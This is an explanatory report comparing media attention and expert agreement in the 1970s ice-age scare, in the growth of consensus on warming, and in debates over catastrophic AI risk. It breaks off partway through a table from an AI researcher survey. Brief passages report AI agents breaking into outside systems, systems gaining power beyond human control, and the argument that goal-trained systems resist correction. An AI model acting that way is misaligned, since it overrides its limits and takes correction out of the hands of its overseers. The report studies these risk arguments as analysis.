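# Media attention and expert agreement in past climate and technology scares, and what they say about AI risk

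## What is being compared, and why

Public warnings about large dangers have a mixed record, and people often judge a new one by how earlier ones turned out. The most familiar example is from the 1970s, when American magazines and newspapers ran stories about a coming ice age, and the world then grew warmer. Critics of climate science have used those stories ever since. They ask, as Fleck and Connolley (2008) put it, why anyone should believe climate scientists about warming when they announced an ice age in the 1970s. The broadcaster Sean Hannity, quoted at the start of Skeptical Science's *What were climate scientists predicting in the 1970s?*, asked how anyone could believe "the same people" who had forecast an ice age. The Patriot Post's *A New Ice Age?* (2025) described new research on a weakening Atlantic current as a trip back to the 1970s.

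Writers have since applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics", all of them mistaken. The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) cited Al Gore's forecast that the Arctic would have no summer ice by 2014 as a reason to distrust people who warn about AI. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, placed the AI warnings at the end of a long series of failed predictions of world war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on a century of predictions that technology would end civilisation, sees a similar pattern but concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be assessed separately.

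Gore is a politician, journalists wrote the ice-age stories, and several of today's AI warnings come from people who build the systems. The argument treats them all as one kind of speaker. It also equates news coverage with scientists' opinion, and how things turned out with the evidence people had beforehand.

### Agreement, attention, credibility and truth

Expert agreement is the share of qualified people, or of relevant papers, that took the same position on a risk at a given date. The result depends on who counts as qualified and how the position is defined. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI because reporters treat people in the industry as the authorities and critics only as sceptics. Somebody can also think AI dangerous and still reject a particular forecast. Marcus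 (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 but accepts "many real risks", so he would count among experts who "worry about AI" but not among those who expect extinction within five years.

When experts answer with probabilities instead of yes or no, it also matters how far apart their estimates are (their dispersion). An average of 10 per cent could come from a group in which nearly everyone says 10, or from one in which most say zero and a few say 90. A common measure of dispersion is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

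Public attention is the amount of news coverage, searching or public concern that a subject receives in a period, whether or not the coverage is right. It can rise when the science has barely changed. In *The Public and Climate* (2018), the historian Spencer Weart writes that in the middle of the twentieth century, people who had thought the atmosphere too vast for humans to disturb came to think the opposite within about a decade. He attributes the change to deadly smog, rain-making experiments and the arrival of nuclear energy, not to new findings about global warming. Similarly, Prospect notes that the AI warnings that drew attention in September 2026 repeated claims others had made for years.

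Credibility is how much reason there is, on the evidence available at the time, to believe a warning, so a credible warning may still prove wrong. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold rise in aerosols, fine industrial particles in the air, might be enough to set off an ice age. Critics soon pointed out flaws, some of which the two had acknowledged themselves. Later work with data from volcanic eruptions showed that their paper had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008, *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*). Readers had some reason to take the calculation seriously in 1971 but much less by 1978, and they could judge this from the research without waiting to see whether an ice age came.

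In this report, a true warning is one that later evidence upheld, and a false alarm is one that later evidence rejected. Sorting past warnings this way is harder than lists of failed prophecies suggest. Lewis counts among the failures a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. A pandemic did follow, but by CSIS's figure it killed 7 million in three years, so the prediction was right about the event and wrong about the number. Pollution is hard to classify for a different reason. Palladium lists it among the apocalypses that never came, but also reports that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up during the 1970s, so the forecast of what unchecked pollution would do was never tested.

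Warnings given as probabilities are hard to check against what happens. If someone gives AI a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity within a decade and humanity survives, that is the outcome the forecaster thought nine times likelier. Mueller mocks this as a way for alarmists to declare themselves "90 percent right". The complaint is partly fair, because a single forecast of this kind is almost impossible to prove wrong. For the same reason, though, humanity's survival would not show that the forecast had been foolish.

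### Three cases

**The cooling trend and the ice-age stories.** In 1963 the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell combined records from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and cooled since. By the early 1970s scientists widely accepted the cooling trend but could not explain it well. Reid Bryson, another climatologist, blamed dust and smoke from human activity, but Mitchell's calculations suggested there was too little of it to account for the cooling. Meanwhile, geologists were showing that slow changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages, and one group concluded that without human interference the climate would trend towards an ice age over the next several thousand years.

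Droughts, failed harvests and some severe winters then gave reporters recent events to connect to a slow and abstract subject, and magazines such as *Newsweek* ran stories about a cooling world. Three claims were circulating together, with very different levels of support. The measured cooling was real, though Peterson and colleagues note that it came largely from the Northern Hemisphere and that temperatures measured in the south were rising. The idea that particles could cool the planet was sound physics, but the size of the effect was in dispute. The claim that an ice age would arrive within a lifetime was a forecast that few specialists made and that later evidence contradicted.

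The idea that humans are warming the planet is decades older than the cooling stories. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C, though he thought it would take 3,000 years to burn enough fuel to do that. In 1938 the British engineer G. S. Callendar argued that the warming had already begun. Nearly every climate expert rejected his argument, partly because they thought nature was too stable for humans to upset. Callendar was right about the mechanism but probably wrong that it explained the warming of his day, which Weart says scientists later traced mainly to natural causes.

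Better evidence came after 1957, when Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. By 1965 the measurements were good enough for President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers to report that the gas was building up because people burned fossil fuels. In 1978 James Hansen and colleagues checked a climate model against the cooling that followed a volcanic eruption, and concluded that greenhouse warming had come to outweigh the effect of the particles. Later evidence upheld this warning, so it is the true one in the set. It came from the same science and decade as the ice-age stories.

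**Catastrophic AI risk** is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or deaths on a global scale. One possible cause is a failure of alignment, the problem of making a system's behaviour and apparent aims match what people want. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes the fear as one of systems that improve themselves, gain power and become too capable for humans to control. Another possible cause is malicious people using very capable AI tools, which could happen even if the systems did not act independently.

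The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the first route in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put a much starker version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind current AI, also regard the danger as serious, as do some employees of the leading AI companies. Bengio co-chairs a panel of 40 scientists and other experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In a statement the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, Bengio said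 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A person could accept both statements and still think catastrophe very unlikely, because neither gives a probability.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, rejects the claim. He blamed the recent incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems on bad design and poor supervision in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Andrew Ng, who helped to found the research group Google Brain, called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, though he accepts that AI brings real dangers such as cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 falls between the two camps.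 It found, according to Computer Weekly, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might. No later evidence exists to settle the AI case, which is why people compare it with the other two.

### Agreement and attention as a grid

Agreement and attention can each be high or low, which gives the four combinations in the grid below. Agreement means the share of experts who accept that the danger is real. Low agreement can therefore mean either a divided field, like climate science in the early 1970s, or a field united against the warning, like the one Callendar faced.

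| | Low public attention | High public attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Low expert agreement** | Human-caused warming in 1938 | An imminent ice age in the mid-1970s; AI catastrophe in September 2026 |
| **High expert agreement** | Human-caused warming at the end of the 1970s | Human-caused warming by about 2005 |

The ice-age argument takes a case from the upper right cell and treats it as if it had come from the lower right.

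Some of these placements are rough. Magazine coverage of climate in the mid-1970s was high only compared with the very little coverage before it, and Weart judges it low compared with other public issues of the time. "High agreement" at the end of that decade means that scientists had settled on warming as the most likely outcome but were still very uncertain about its size and timing. AI is in the upper row because prominent researchers contradict one another in public. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, since prominent researchers may disagree more or less than their colleagues do.

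A case can also move between cells, and warming has been in three of the four. Experts came to accept it during the 1970s, while most of the public took little notice. The hot summer of 1988 and a few outspoken scientists brought it to public attention, but until around 2005 American news media did not clearly report that scientists had settled the question. Someone who relied on public attention and news coverage would have missed the warning at first and later been years behind on the state of the science.

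### Why the measures must come from the time

Placing a case in the grid requires measures built only from material dated to the period in question. A researcher can do the counting decades later, as Peterson and colleagues did with climate papers from 1965 to 1979, as long as the rules for choosing the papers do not depend on who turned out to be right.

Later recollection is a poor substitute because people tend to remember vivid headlines and forget dull papers. When Senator James Inhofe attacked climate science on the floor of the US Senate in 2003, much of his evidence came from news stories, chiefly *Newsweek*'s article on the cooling world. The Daily Signal's *9 Past Climate Change Forecasts* reprints a 1971 newspaper report of a possible ice age in 50 or 60 years. The 1965 warning to President Johnson about carbon dioxide is harder to retell as an anecdote because it was a 23-page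 appendix to a report on pollution.

People also remember past warnings as more alarming than they were. In the mid-1970s, a National Academy of Sciences study included the guarded statement that there was "a finite probability" of serious worldwide cooling within a century. In 2007, two critics of climate science, S. Fred Singer and Dennis Avery, wrote of the academy experts' "hysterical fears".

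Hindsight can also make scientists seem more prescient than they were. Now that we know the world warmed, it is easy to admire the foresight of the 1965 appendix and forget that other capable people were then unsure whether temperatures would rise or fall. Selecting only the warnings that proved right would bias the comparison, just as selecting only the embarrassing ones would.

Every statement about consensus needs a date because expert opinion can change within a few years. "Scientists in the 1970s" covers both the open argument of 1971 and the far more settled view of 1979, so a quotation from 1971 is little evidence of what scientists thought in 1979. Hannity's complaint about "the same people" doesn't account for the change in evidence in the case of Schneider, who helped write the 1971 paper on aerosols and an ice age, helped write a correction in 1975, and later became well known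 for work on climate change.

Expert opinion on AI has to be dated more precisely than opinion on the earlier scares. AI100, a long-running study at Stanford University, covers the same questions every five years, so its answers can be compared across editions. But the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling within months, so an expert's opinion from 2021 concerns machines very unlike those of 2026. Computer Weekly reported that the experts behind a 2024 interim international report on AI safety differed over how likely the extreme risks were, and that disagreement should be dated to that year. The United Nations panel, which SpaceDaily describes as an attempt to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming, has a mandate to record disagreement as well as consensus and plans to update its findings through the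 year.

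## Counting papers: what research said about cooling, warming and AI risk

Researchers usually measure past agreement among scientists by counting their papers. They collect the articles on a subject from a fixed period, sort them by the position each supports and report the shares. The results depend heavily on which articles they collect and what they count as a position. Different people have counted papers from 1965 to 1979 and concluded that 14, 65 or 83 per cent of those that took a side supported cooling.

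### How the 2008 count worked

The figure of 14 per cent comes from Peterson and colleagues, who searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and JSTOR, an archive of scholarly journals. They searched for "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling", plus other terms that they describe only as less directly relevant. They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of climate science. This made the collection fuller, but they acknowledge that an electronic search alone can't fully reproduce it. They chose the years 1965 to 1979 because people who speak of a cooling consensus usually place it in the 1970s.

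Peterson and colleagues included only papers about climate over the coming decades or century, or about something that affects climate on that timescale. Most of the papers gave no clear forecast of temperatures in 2000, so the team sorted them largely by the effect they described. Scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and human-made aerosols were increasing, so a paper calculating how much doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet counted as warming, and one calculating how much aerosols would cool it counted as cooling. Papers counted as neutral if they projected no change, weighed warming against cooling without choosing, or said scientists knew too little to predict.

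The team left out causes with no clear expected trend, such as volcanic eruptions and proposed fleets of supersonic aircraft. They also left out conference proceedings, but included a few prestigious reports that may not have been peer-reviewed. As a rough measure of influence, they counted each paper's citations through 1983, which gave even the latest papers about four years to be cited.

| | Papers | Share of papers | Citations to 1983 | Share of citations |
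|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooling** | 7 | 10% | 325 | 12% |
| **Neutral** | 20 | 28% | 424 | 15% |
| **Warming** | 44 | 62% | 2,043 | 73% |
| **Total** | 71 | 100% | 2,792 | 100% |

Without the neutral papers, 7 of the remaining 51 (14 per cent) supported cooling and 86 per cent supported warming. The 86 per cent figure is misleading because some of the neutral papers came from scientists who thought that nobody yet knew enough to say, which is evidence about how far the field agreed. With those papers included, 62 per cent supported warming, which is a clear majority but not much of a consensus. The count is therefore much stronger evidence against a cooling consensus than for a warming one.

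Peterson and colleagues listed every paper with its date, so readers can regroup them. From 1965 to 1971 there were 3 cooling papers, 2 neutral and 5 warming. In 1971 alone there were 2 cooling papers, 1 neutral and none on warming, the only year in which cooling came out ahead. From 1976 to 1979 there were 2 cooling papers, 9 neutral and 24 warming. Someone who read the journals in 1971 could reasonably have thought the question open, though ten papers in seven years is a very small literature in which to look for a consensus.

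Because of the sorting rule, the columns record physical effects more than what the authors expected to happen. A scientist who calculated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, but privately thought that dust would outweigh it, would still have produced a warming paper. The reverse is true of the cooling column. Peterson and colleagues judged that only two papers on the list got the direction of the effect wrong, one cooling and one warming. The other six cooling papers described something real, and later work refined their findings without reversing them.

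The people counting were not disinterested either. In their summary, Fleck and Connolley wrote that Connolley had "devoted years" to debunking the ice-age story. The paper reports no second reader who sorted the articles independently, a check that later counts used. In 2008, a commenter on the summary warned the two to expect a "citation fight", in which critics would produce other papers and complain about the choice of journals. The fight he predicted began eight years later.

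### The paper with 144 citations

The seven cooling papers averaged 46 citations each, the same as the warming papers. But 144 of their 325 citations, or 44 per cent, went to a single article, the 1971 calculation by Rasool and Schneider. The other six averaged 30.

In *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols*, Rasool and Schneider compared the warming from carbon dioxide with the cooling from dust and smoke. They modelled the air as a single average column, 30 kilometres high and divided into 60 layers, with cloud over half the Earth. The planet's temperature is steady when the heat it radiates to space equals the sunlight it absorbs. They changed the amount of carbon dioxide or dust, recalculated both flows and looked for the surface temperature that would balance them again.

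For dust, the main question is how much more sunlight the planet reflects. Suppose a layer of haze reflects a fraction *r* of the sunlight that hits it and lets a fraction *t* through, and the ground beneath reflects a fraction *s*. Some light bounces straight off the haze. Some passes through, bounces off the ground and passes out again, which contributes *t* × *s* × *t*. A little bounces several times between ground and haze before it escapes. Adding up all the bounces gives the reflectivity of haze and ground together:

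*A* = *r* + *t*²*s* / (1 − *rs*)

Rasool and Schneider assumed that the ground reflects 10 per cent of sunlight on average. With a haze that reflects 5 per cent of the light and absorbs none, the formula gives a combined reflectivity of about 14 per cent, so the surface receives less energy and cools. But over snow that reflects 80 per cent, a sootier haze that reflects 5 per cent and absorbs 10 per cent would lower the combined reflectivity to about 65 per cent and warm the planet. Rasool and Schneider noted that the cooling they calculated depended on the haze making the Earth brighter.

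In their model, the dust cut incoming sunlight but hardly affected outgoing heat. Its optical depth was only about a tenth as great for infrared radiation as for visible light, and it lay within a kilometre of the ground, where the air is nearly as warm as the surface. Quadrupling the existing dust cooled the surface by as much as 3.5°C, which they thought was enough to trigger an ice age if it lasted several years.

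The step from this calculation to a forecast was much weaker. They cited a projection that humanity's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in 50 years, and said the cooling would follow if this quadrupled the dust in the air. They added that nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by then.

The argument had several flaws. The model gave only 0.8°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide and less than 2°C for an eightfold rise. The paper acknowledged in a footnote that the first figure was less than a third of what Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had found with another model in 1967. The American Institute of Physics' *Aerosols* (2026), a chapter in its history of climate science, adds that the model did not allow for changes in cloud or in the vertical movement of air, and that the ice-age scenario needed a growth in aerosols "beyond anything possible".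 Rain washes such particles out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The main industrial countries were also passing clean-air laws.

Robert Charlson and colleagues also challenged the assumption that the haze lay mostly below the clouds, where it could affect only the cloudless half of the Earth. Rasool and Schneider replied in *Response* (1972), agreeing that their conclusions were "critically dependent" on their model's assumptions. In the 1975 correction, which Schneider wrote with Clifford Mass, carbon dioxide dominated temperatures soon after 1980. Schneider therefore appears in all three of Peterson's columns, with a cooling paper in 1971, a neutral one in 1972 and a warming one in 1975.

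The 1971 article's 144 citations show that people knew it and found it worth mentioning, but not that they agreed with it, because scientists cite papers they are attacking as well as papers they accept. AIP lists four groups who criticized the article in print between 1972 and 1975, and one of them, Petr Chylek and James Coakley, wrote another of the seven cooling papers. Others relied on the article uncritically. In 1976 a scientist named Dunbar repeated its low figure for carbon dioxide in a paper on northern development, a year after Schneider had corrected it. The 2,043 citations in the warming column have the same limitation.

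### The critics' recounts

The two main recounts come from critics of mainstream climate science, who published them on blogs. *Massive Cover-up Exposed* (Richard, 2020), a list that first appeared in 2016, counts 285 papers from 1960 to 1989 as at odds with a warming consensus, 220 of them from 1965 to 1979. *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth* (McFarlane, 2018) merged that list with Peterson's, sorted the papers again, and found 86 cooling papers, 58 neutral and 46 warming.

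| Count, 1965–1979 | What the cooling column holds | Cooling | Neutral | Warming | Cooling share, neutral papers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peterson and colleagues** | Support for future cooling within about a century | 7 | 20 | 44 | 14% |
| **McFarlane** | An expectation that cooling will continue or begin, on any timescale | 86 | 58 | 46 | 65% |
| **Richard** | Also reports of past cooling, and doubts about the effect of carbon dioxide | 220 | Not counted | 44 (Peterson's) | 83% |

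Richard argues for the wider definition because the cooling scare of the 1970s was mainly about the cooling that had already happened and its effects on harvests and weather. A count restricted to forecasts leaves out most of that worry. This is a reasonable point about what people feared at the time, but it doesn't support the ice-age argument against climate science, which holds that scientists made a confident prediction that failed. Reporting that temperatures had fallen since 1940 was not a prediction, and scientists who went on to forecast warming reported the same fall.

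His headings show how broad the definition is. He lists 156 of the 285 papers under cooling since 1940 or forecasts of further cooling. He includes the other 129 for reasons such as a low estimate of carbon dioxide's effect, a discussion of uncertainty in climate models, or evidence that some past period was warmer. Other people drop this distinction when they repeat the total. May (2020), for example, describes all 285 as papers that disagreed that the world would warm.

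In *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, written for the website Skeptical Science, Kirtley (2018) went through Richard's list. He found that three papers were entered twice and that the numbering ran to 307. More seriously, Richard had not described his search and had added no warming or neutral papers to Peterson's, which suggests that he looked only for cooling papers. Richard also listed about a quarter of Peterson's 71 papers, all as evidence for cooling. In his 83 per cent calculation, he counted one of these, a short 1970 article by George Benton, both among the 44 warming papers and among the papers he set against them.

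In the second part of his reply, Kirtley read some of the 35 papers that Richard had picked as samples. One is about past mammal migrations and was included because armadillos had recently retreated from the northern part of their range after some cold winters. Another, from 1984, reports a "decreasing" temperature range, meaning that the gap between day and night temperatures had narrowed, and gives greenhouse warming as a possible explanation. The title of a third, by Hurd Willett, asks whether recent changes in climate pointed to an imminent ice age, and Willett's answer was "an emphatic NO". Kirtley conceded that Peterson's count had probably missed one paper, published by George Kukla in 1972, which suggested that average temperatures might fall by about 1°C over the next hundred years.

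Selective quotation of this sort is older than Richard's list. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a prediction from a 1972 National Science Board report that the present warm period should be drawing to an end. He left out the next sentence, in which the board called it "possible, or even likely" that human interference had already put the climate on a different path. Peterson and colleagues took both sentences into account and classified the report as neutral.

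McFarlane's recount is the better of the two. He threw out many of Richard's papers as irrelevant and moved 16 others out of the cooling category. He explained his rule, kept a neutral category and published his changes. He also fairly criticizes the coverage of Peterson and colleagues' search, which was built around meteorology journals and could easily have missed work by geologists. It included only one paper from *Quaternary Research*, a journal concerned with the ice ages. McFarlane found 19 more and classed 15 of them as cooling.

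Kirtley wrote six months before McFarlane and so does not answer him, but McFarlane's tables show where his result comes from. McFarlane reclassified 13 of Peterson's papers, all away from warming or towards cooling. Some of these changes are debatable. He classified a 1979 paper by Carl Sagan and colleagues as cooling because it projected about 1°C of cooling from changes in land use by the end of the 21st century. But the passage he quotes goes on to say that this would at least partly offset the warming expected from carbon dioxide, which sounds more like a neutral paper.

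Even if all 13 changes are correct, Peterson's 71 papers would divide into 14 cooling, 20 neutral and 37 warming, so warming would still lead by more than two to one. The reversal comes from the other 119 papers, all but two of which came from Richard's list. McFarlane sorted them more carefully than Richard had, but sorting cannot correct the bias in a list compiled by looking for cooling. McFarlane's rule also sets no limit on the timescale, so a paper predicting an ice age in several thousand years could count. By his own account, the 30 papers that mention a new ice age or a return of the Little Ice Age place it anywhere from a few decades to several millennia ahead.

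How a paper is classified can depend heavily on who reads it, as Benton's article shows. In two pages he wrote that the Earth had cooled since 1940, that volcanoes had probably done more than human pollution, and that the rise in carbon dioxide, if it continued, would warm the world by about 0.6°C by 2000. Peterson and colleagues classified the article as warming, Richard as cooling and McFarlane as neutral.

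The critics' best evidence may come from two sources that Richard quotes rather than from a count of papers. In 1985, Thomas Stewart and Michael Glantz wrote that one could "effectively argue" that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was of a move towards a new ice age. According to a 1974 report by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the British climatologist Hubert Lamb had examined 27 forecasting methods and found that 22 predicted cooling for the rest of the century. Neither source settles the matter, because Stewart and Glantz were looking back after a decade and Lamb's figures are for methods rather than scientists. But the CIA report dates from the period, and it shows that a respected specialist could give officials good reason to expect some cooling.

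Although the three percentages differ, both sides describe a field that moved towards warming during the 1970s. McFarlane's own figures for 1977 to 1979 have warming slightly ahead, by 52 per cent to 48, and Stewart and Glantz thought that the prevailing view had reversed by the late 1970s. The two sides disagree about where the field started. It probably started without a settled view, since few papers in 1970 dealt with the coming century. Schneider later told Science News, in *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was*, that scientists had only begun to study climate trends at the time, so the chance of finding evidence against any given hypothesis was fairly high.

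### The same method applied to warming

Counts of later papers faced a different difficulty because most scientists writing about climate no longer argued over the cause. In *Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts, or summaries, of 928 papers published in journals between 1993 and 2003. She found them by searching a database for "global climate change" and sorted them into six groups: explicit endorsement of the view that humans were changing the climate, rejection of that view, studies of impacts, proposals for reducing the change, methods, and studies of ancient climates.

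Oreskes counted the first three groups, which made up 75 per cent of the papers, as accepting the consensus explicitly or by implication. The other 25 per cent, on methods and ancient climates, took no position. No papers fell into the rejection group. This last result is more solid than the 75 per cent figure, which depends on assuming that people who study the effects of climate change accept that humans are causing it. They usually do, but a biologist can measure how warmer water affects fish without having a view on why the water is warmer.

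Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* counted six more widely covered studies of scientific agreement after hers. The best known is a 2013 paper by John Cook and colleagues, whose figure of 97 per cent Richard calls "predetermined". Volunteers collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched "global warming" or "global climate change". Two people rated each abstract on a seven-point scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection of human causes, without seeing the authors, journal or date. They disagreed on a third of the ratings at first and on 16 per cent after comparing notes, and a third person settled the rest.

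The results were as follows:

| Position on human causes | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorses** | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| **No position** | 7,930 | 66.4% | Excluded |
| **Uncertain** | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| **Rejects** | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |

Critics object that the true figure is 32.6 per cent, because two thirds of the abstracts did not endorse anything. The usual reply is that scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept. Some evidence supports this. The team invited authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,189 authors rated 2,142 papers. They rated 54 per cent of the papers whose abstracts had seemed to take no position as endorsing human causes. Across all the rated papers, the share that took no position fell to 36 per cent, while agreement among the rest stayed at 97 per cent. However, only 14 per cent of the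 invited authors responded, and those who accept the consensus may have been more likely to take part.

In 2014 the economist Richard Tol made a more technical criticism, arguing that many papers in the sample were irrelevant to the cause of warming and that the ratings contained errors. His correction for the errors lowered agreement to 91 per cent. Cook and his co-authors replied that this correction implied about 300 more papers rejecting human causes, which nobody had found. When a category is rare, even a low error rate can distort its count. If raters had wrongly marked 2 per cent of the 11,944 abstracts as rejections, they would have created about 239 false ones, three times the 78 rejections they actually recorded.

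Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry updated the count in 2021. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four whose abstracts were sceptical of human-caused warming. They then searched the full set for phrases that sceptics tend to use and found 28 sceptical papers. They put agreement above 99 per cent. Their method most directly measured how rarely journal papers reject human causes. That may be the most useful measure for a mature subject, since a researcher with good evidence against human causes would have strong reason to publish it.

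The 2013 count dropped abstracts that did not address the cause of warming, but it kept the 40 that called the cause uncertain. McFarlane cites that count as grounds for dropping Peterson's neutral papers from the 1970s, but many of those papers belong with the 40 that were kept.

### Could anyone count papers on AI risk?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for catastrophic AI risk, with papers sorted by whether they support the claim, reject it or take no position. Labour is no longer the main obstacle, because language models can do much of the sorting. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to sort 31,252 news articles, first by whether they described an effect of AI and then by the type of risk. They checked the first step against 300 articles they had labelled themselves. The model scored 0.82 on a scale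 where 1 is perfect, which is good enough for finding common subjects in a large body of news. But it found effects in 67 per cent of the articles, compared with 77 per cent in the hand-labelled sample, so it probably missed a fair number. Errors at that rate would outnumber the papers in a category as small as the rejections in the 2013 climate count.

A harder problem is that most AI papers have no reason to mention catastrophe. Researchers who improve translation systems or methods of reading medical scans will not discuss human extinction in their abstracts, whatever they think about it. People counting climate papers could sometimes infer a position from the subject, because a proposal for cutting emissions makes little sense unless emissions matter. That inference fails for AI. Researchers may work on alignment because they fear a loss of control, but also because a system that ignores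 its instructions is a poor product. Those who make AI more capable may think the danger is imaginary, or real but worth accepting. Counting every safety paper as a warning and every capability paper as a dismissal would mainly measure how much money each kind of research receives.

Counting only papers that discuss catastrophe makes matters worse, because people choose whether to write about it. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers in which 50 think the danger is serious and write four papers each about it, while the other 950 write 20 rebuttals in total. Of the 220 papers, 200, or 91 per cent, would support the view that the danger is serious, though only 5 per cent of the researchers hold it. A count could also understate concern, if many researchers worried privately but thought the subject too speculative to publish on. Climate research had less of this problem by the 1990s, since anyone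 who studied the causes of warming had to deal with carbon dioxide whether or not it alarmed them.

Much of the argument about AI risk also takes place outside journals. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares made their cases in books, LeCun gave his view of the recent incidents in an interview, and the United Nations panel published a report. Peterson and colleagues could leave out popular books and magazines because the scientists of the 1970s also set out their reasoning in journals. Applying the same rule to AI would remove several of the best-known statements on both sides. But without it, someone would have to decide whether a blog post by a leading researcher counts as much as an article, and whether ten posts by the same researcher count ten times.

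The positions themselves are harder to sort. Warming and cooling are opposite directions, whereas the dispute over AI is largely about probability. A paper that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent could count as "serious risk", since few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing, or as "unlikely", since its author expects things to go well. Waiting four years for citations to accumulate, as Peterson and colleagues did, would also mean recording views on AI systems long out of use.

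A count could still answer a narrower question. A reviewer could collect the papers that test or analyse one specific argument, such as that a system trained to pursue a goal will resist correction, and report how many find support for it and under what conditions. That would be useful evidence on the argument, but it would not measure the share of the field that accepts the danger. Most researchers in the field have written nothing on the subject, and the only way to learn what they think is to ask them.

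## Asking experts: surveys of climate scientists and AI researchers

Surveys reach people who have never published on a question, and they record an overall judgement, whereas a paper often deals with a single effect. But the result depends on whom the organisers count as experts, how they word the question and who replies. In surveys about AI, these choices have moved the typical answer from 5 per cent to about 50.

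### Climate scientists

In 1977, two years after *Newsweek*'s article on the cooling world, the National Defense University in Washington asked 24 climatologists from seven countries what they expected of the climate by 2000. As a group, they thought it would most likely resemble the climate of the previous 30 years, with a slight lean towards warming. They saw only a one-in-five chance that global temperature would fall by more than 0.3°C or rise by more than 0.6°C. The world warmed by about 0.4 to 0.5°C, within that range.

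These answers were more tentative than the journal papers of the time. Among the papers from 1976 to 1979 that Peterson and his colleagues counted, 24 pointed to warming and 2 to cooling. Both results can be right, because most of the papers described a single effect, while the climatologists had to weigh all the effects together over a fairly short period. A panel of 24 is small, but its answers are hard to reconcile with a consensus on a coming ice age, and they don't show a firm consensus on warming either.

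In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked roughly 10,000 Earth scientists whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. About 31 per cent replied, and 82 per cent of those said yes. Agreement was 47 per cent among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, and 97 per cent among climate specialists who had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change.

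The 97 per cent figure is 75 people out of 77. The group was small because few Earth scientists met the definition, and a large majority of the full sample also answered yes. Critics often object to the group's size, but a better objection is that "significant" is vague, since someone who blamed humans for a third of the warming could have answered yes.

Krista Myers, Doran and others repeated the survey for a 2021 paper, this time asking whether the Earth was warming *mostly* because of human activity. Of the 2,780 scientists who replied, 91 per cent agreed. So did 98.7 per cent of 153 people whose publications confirmed them as climate experts, and all of those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019. The rise in agreement with expertise matters because, if the case for human causes convinced only people who didn't know the evidence well, those who knew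 it best should have been the most doubtful.

### Four rounds of one AI survey

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times. Her team counts anyone who has recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 they wrote to researchers from two conferences, and in 2023 and 2024 to researchers from six venues. Most of the people they contact therefore know how AI systems work, but only a few specialise in whether those systems could cause a catastrophe.

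The survey's main question about catastrophe, introduced in 2022, asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An older question asks people to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of very capable AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The survey also asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

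| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 352 | 21% | 5% (older question) | 2061 |
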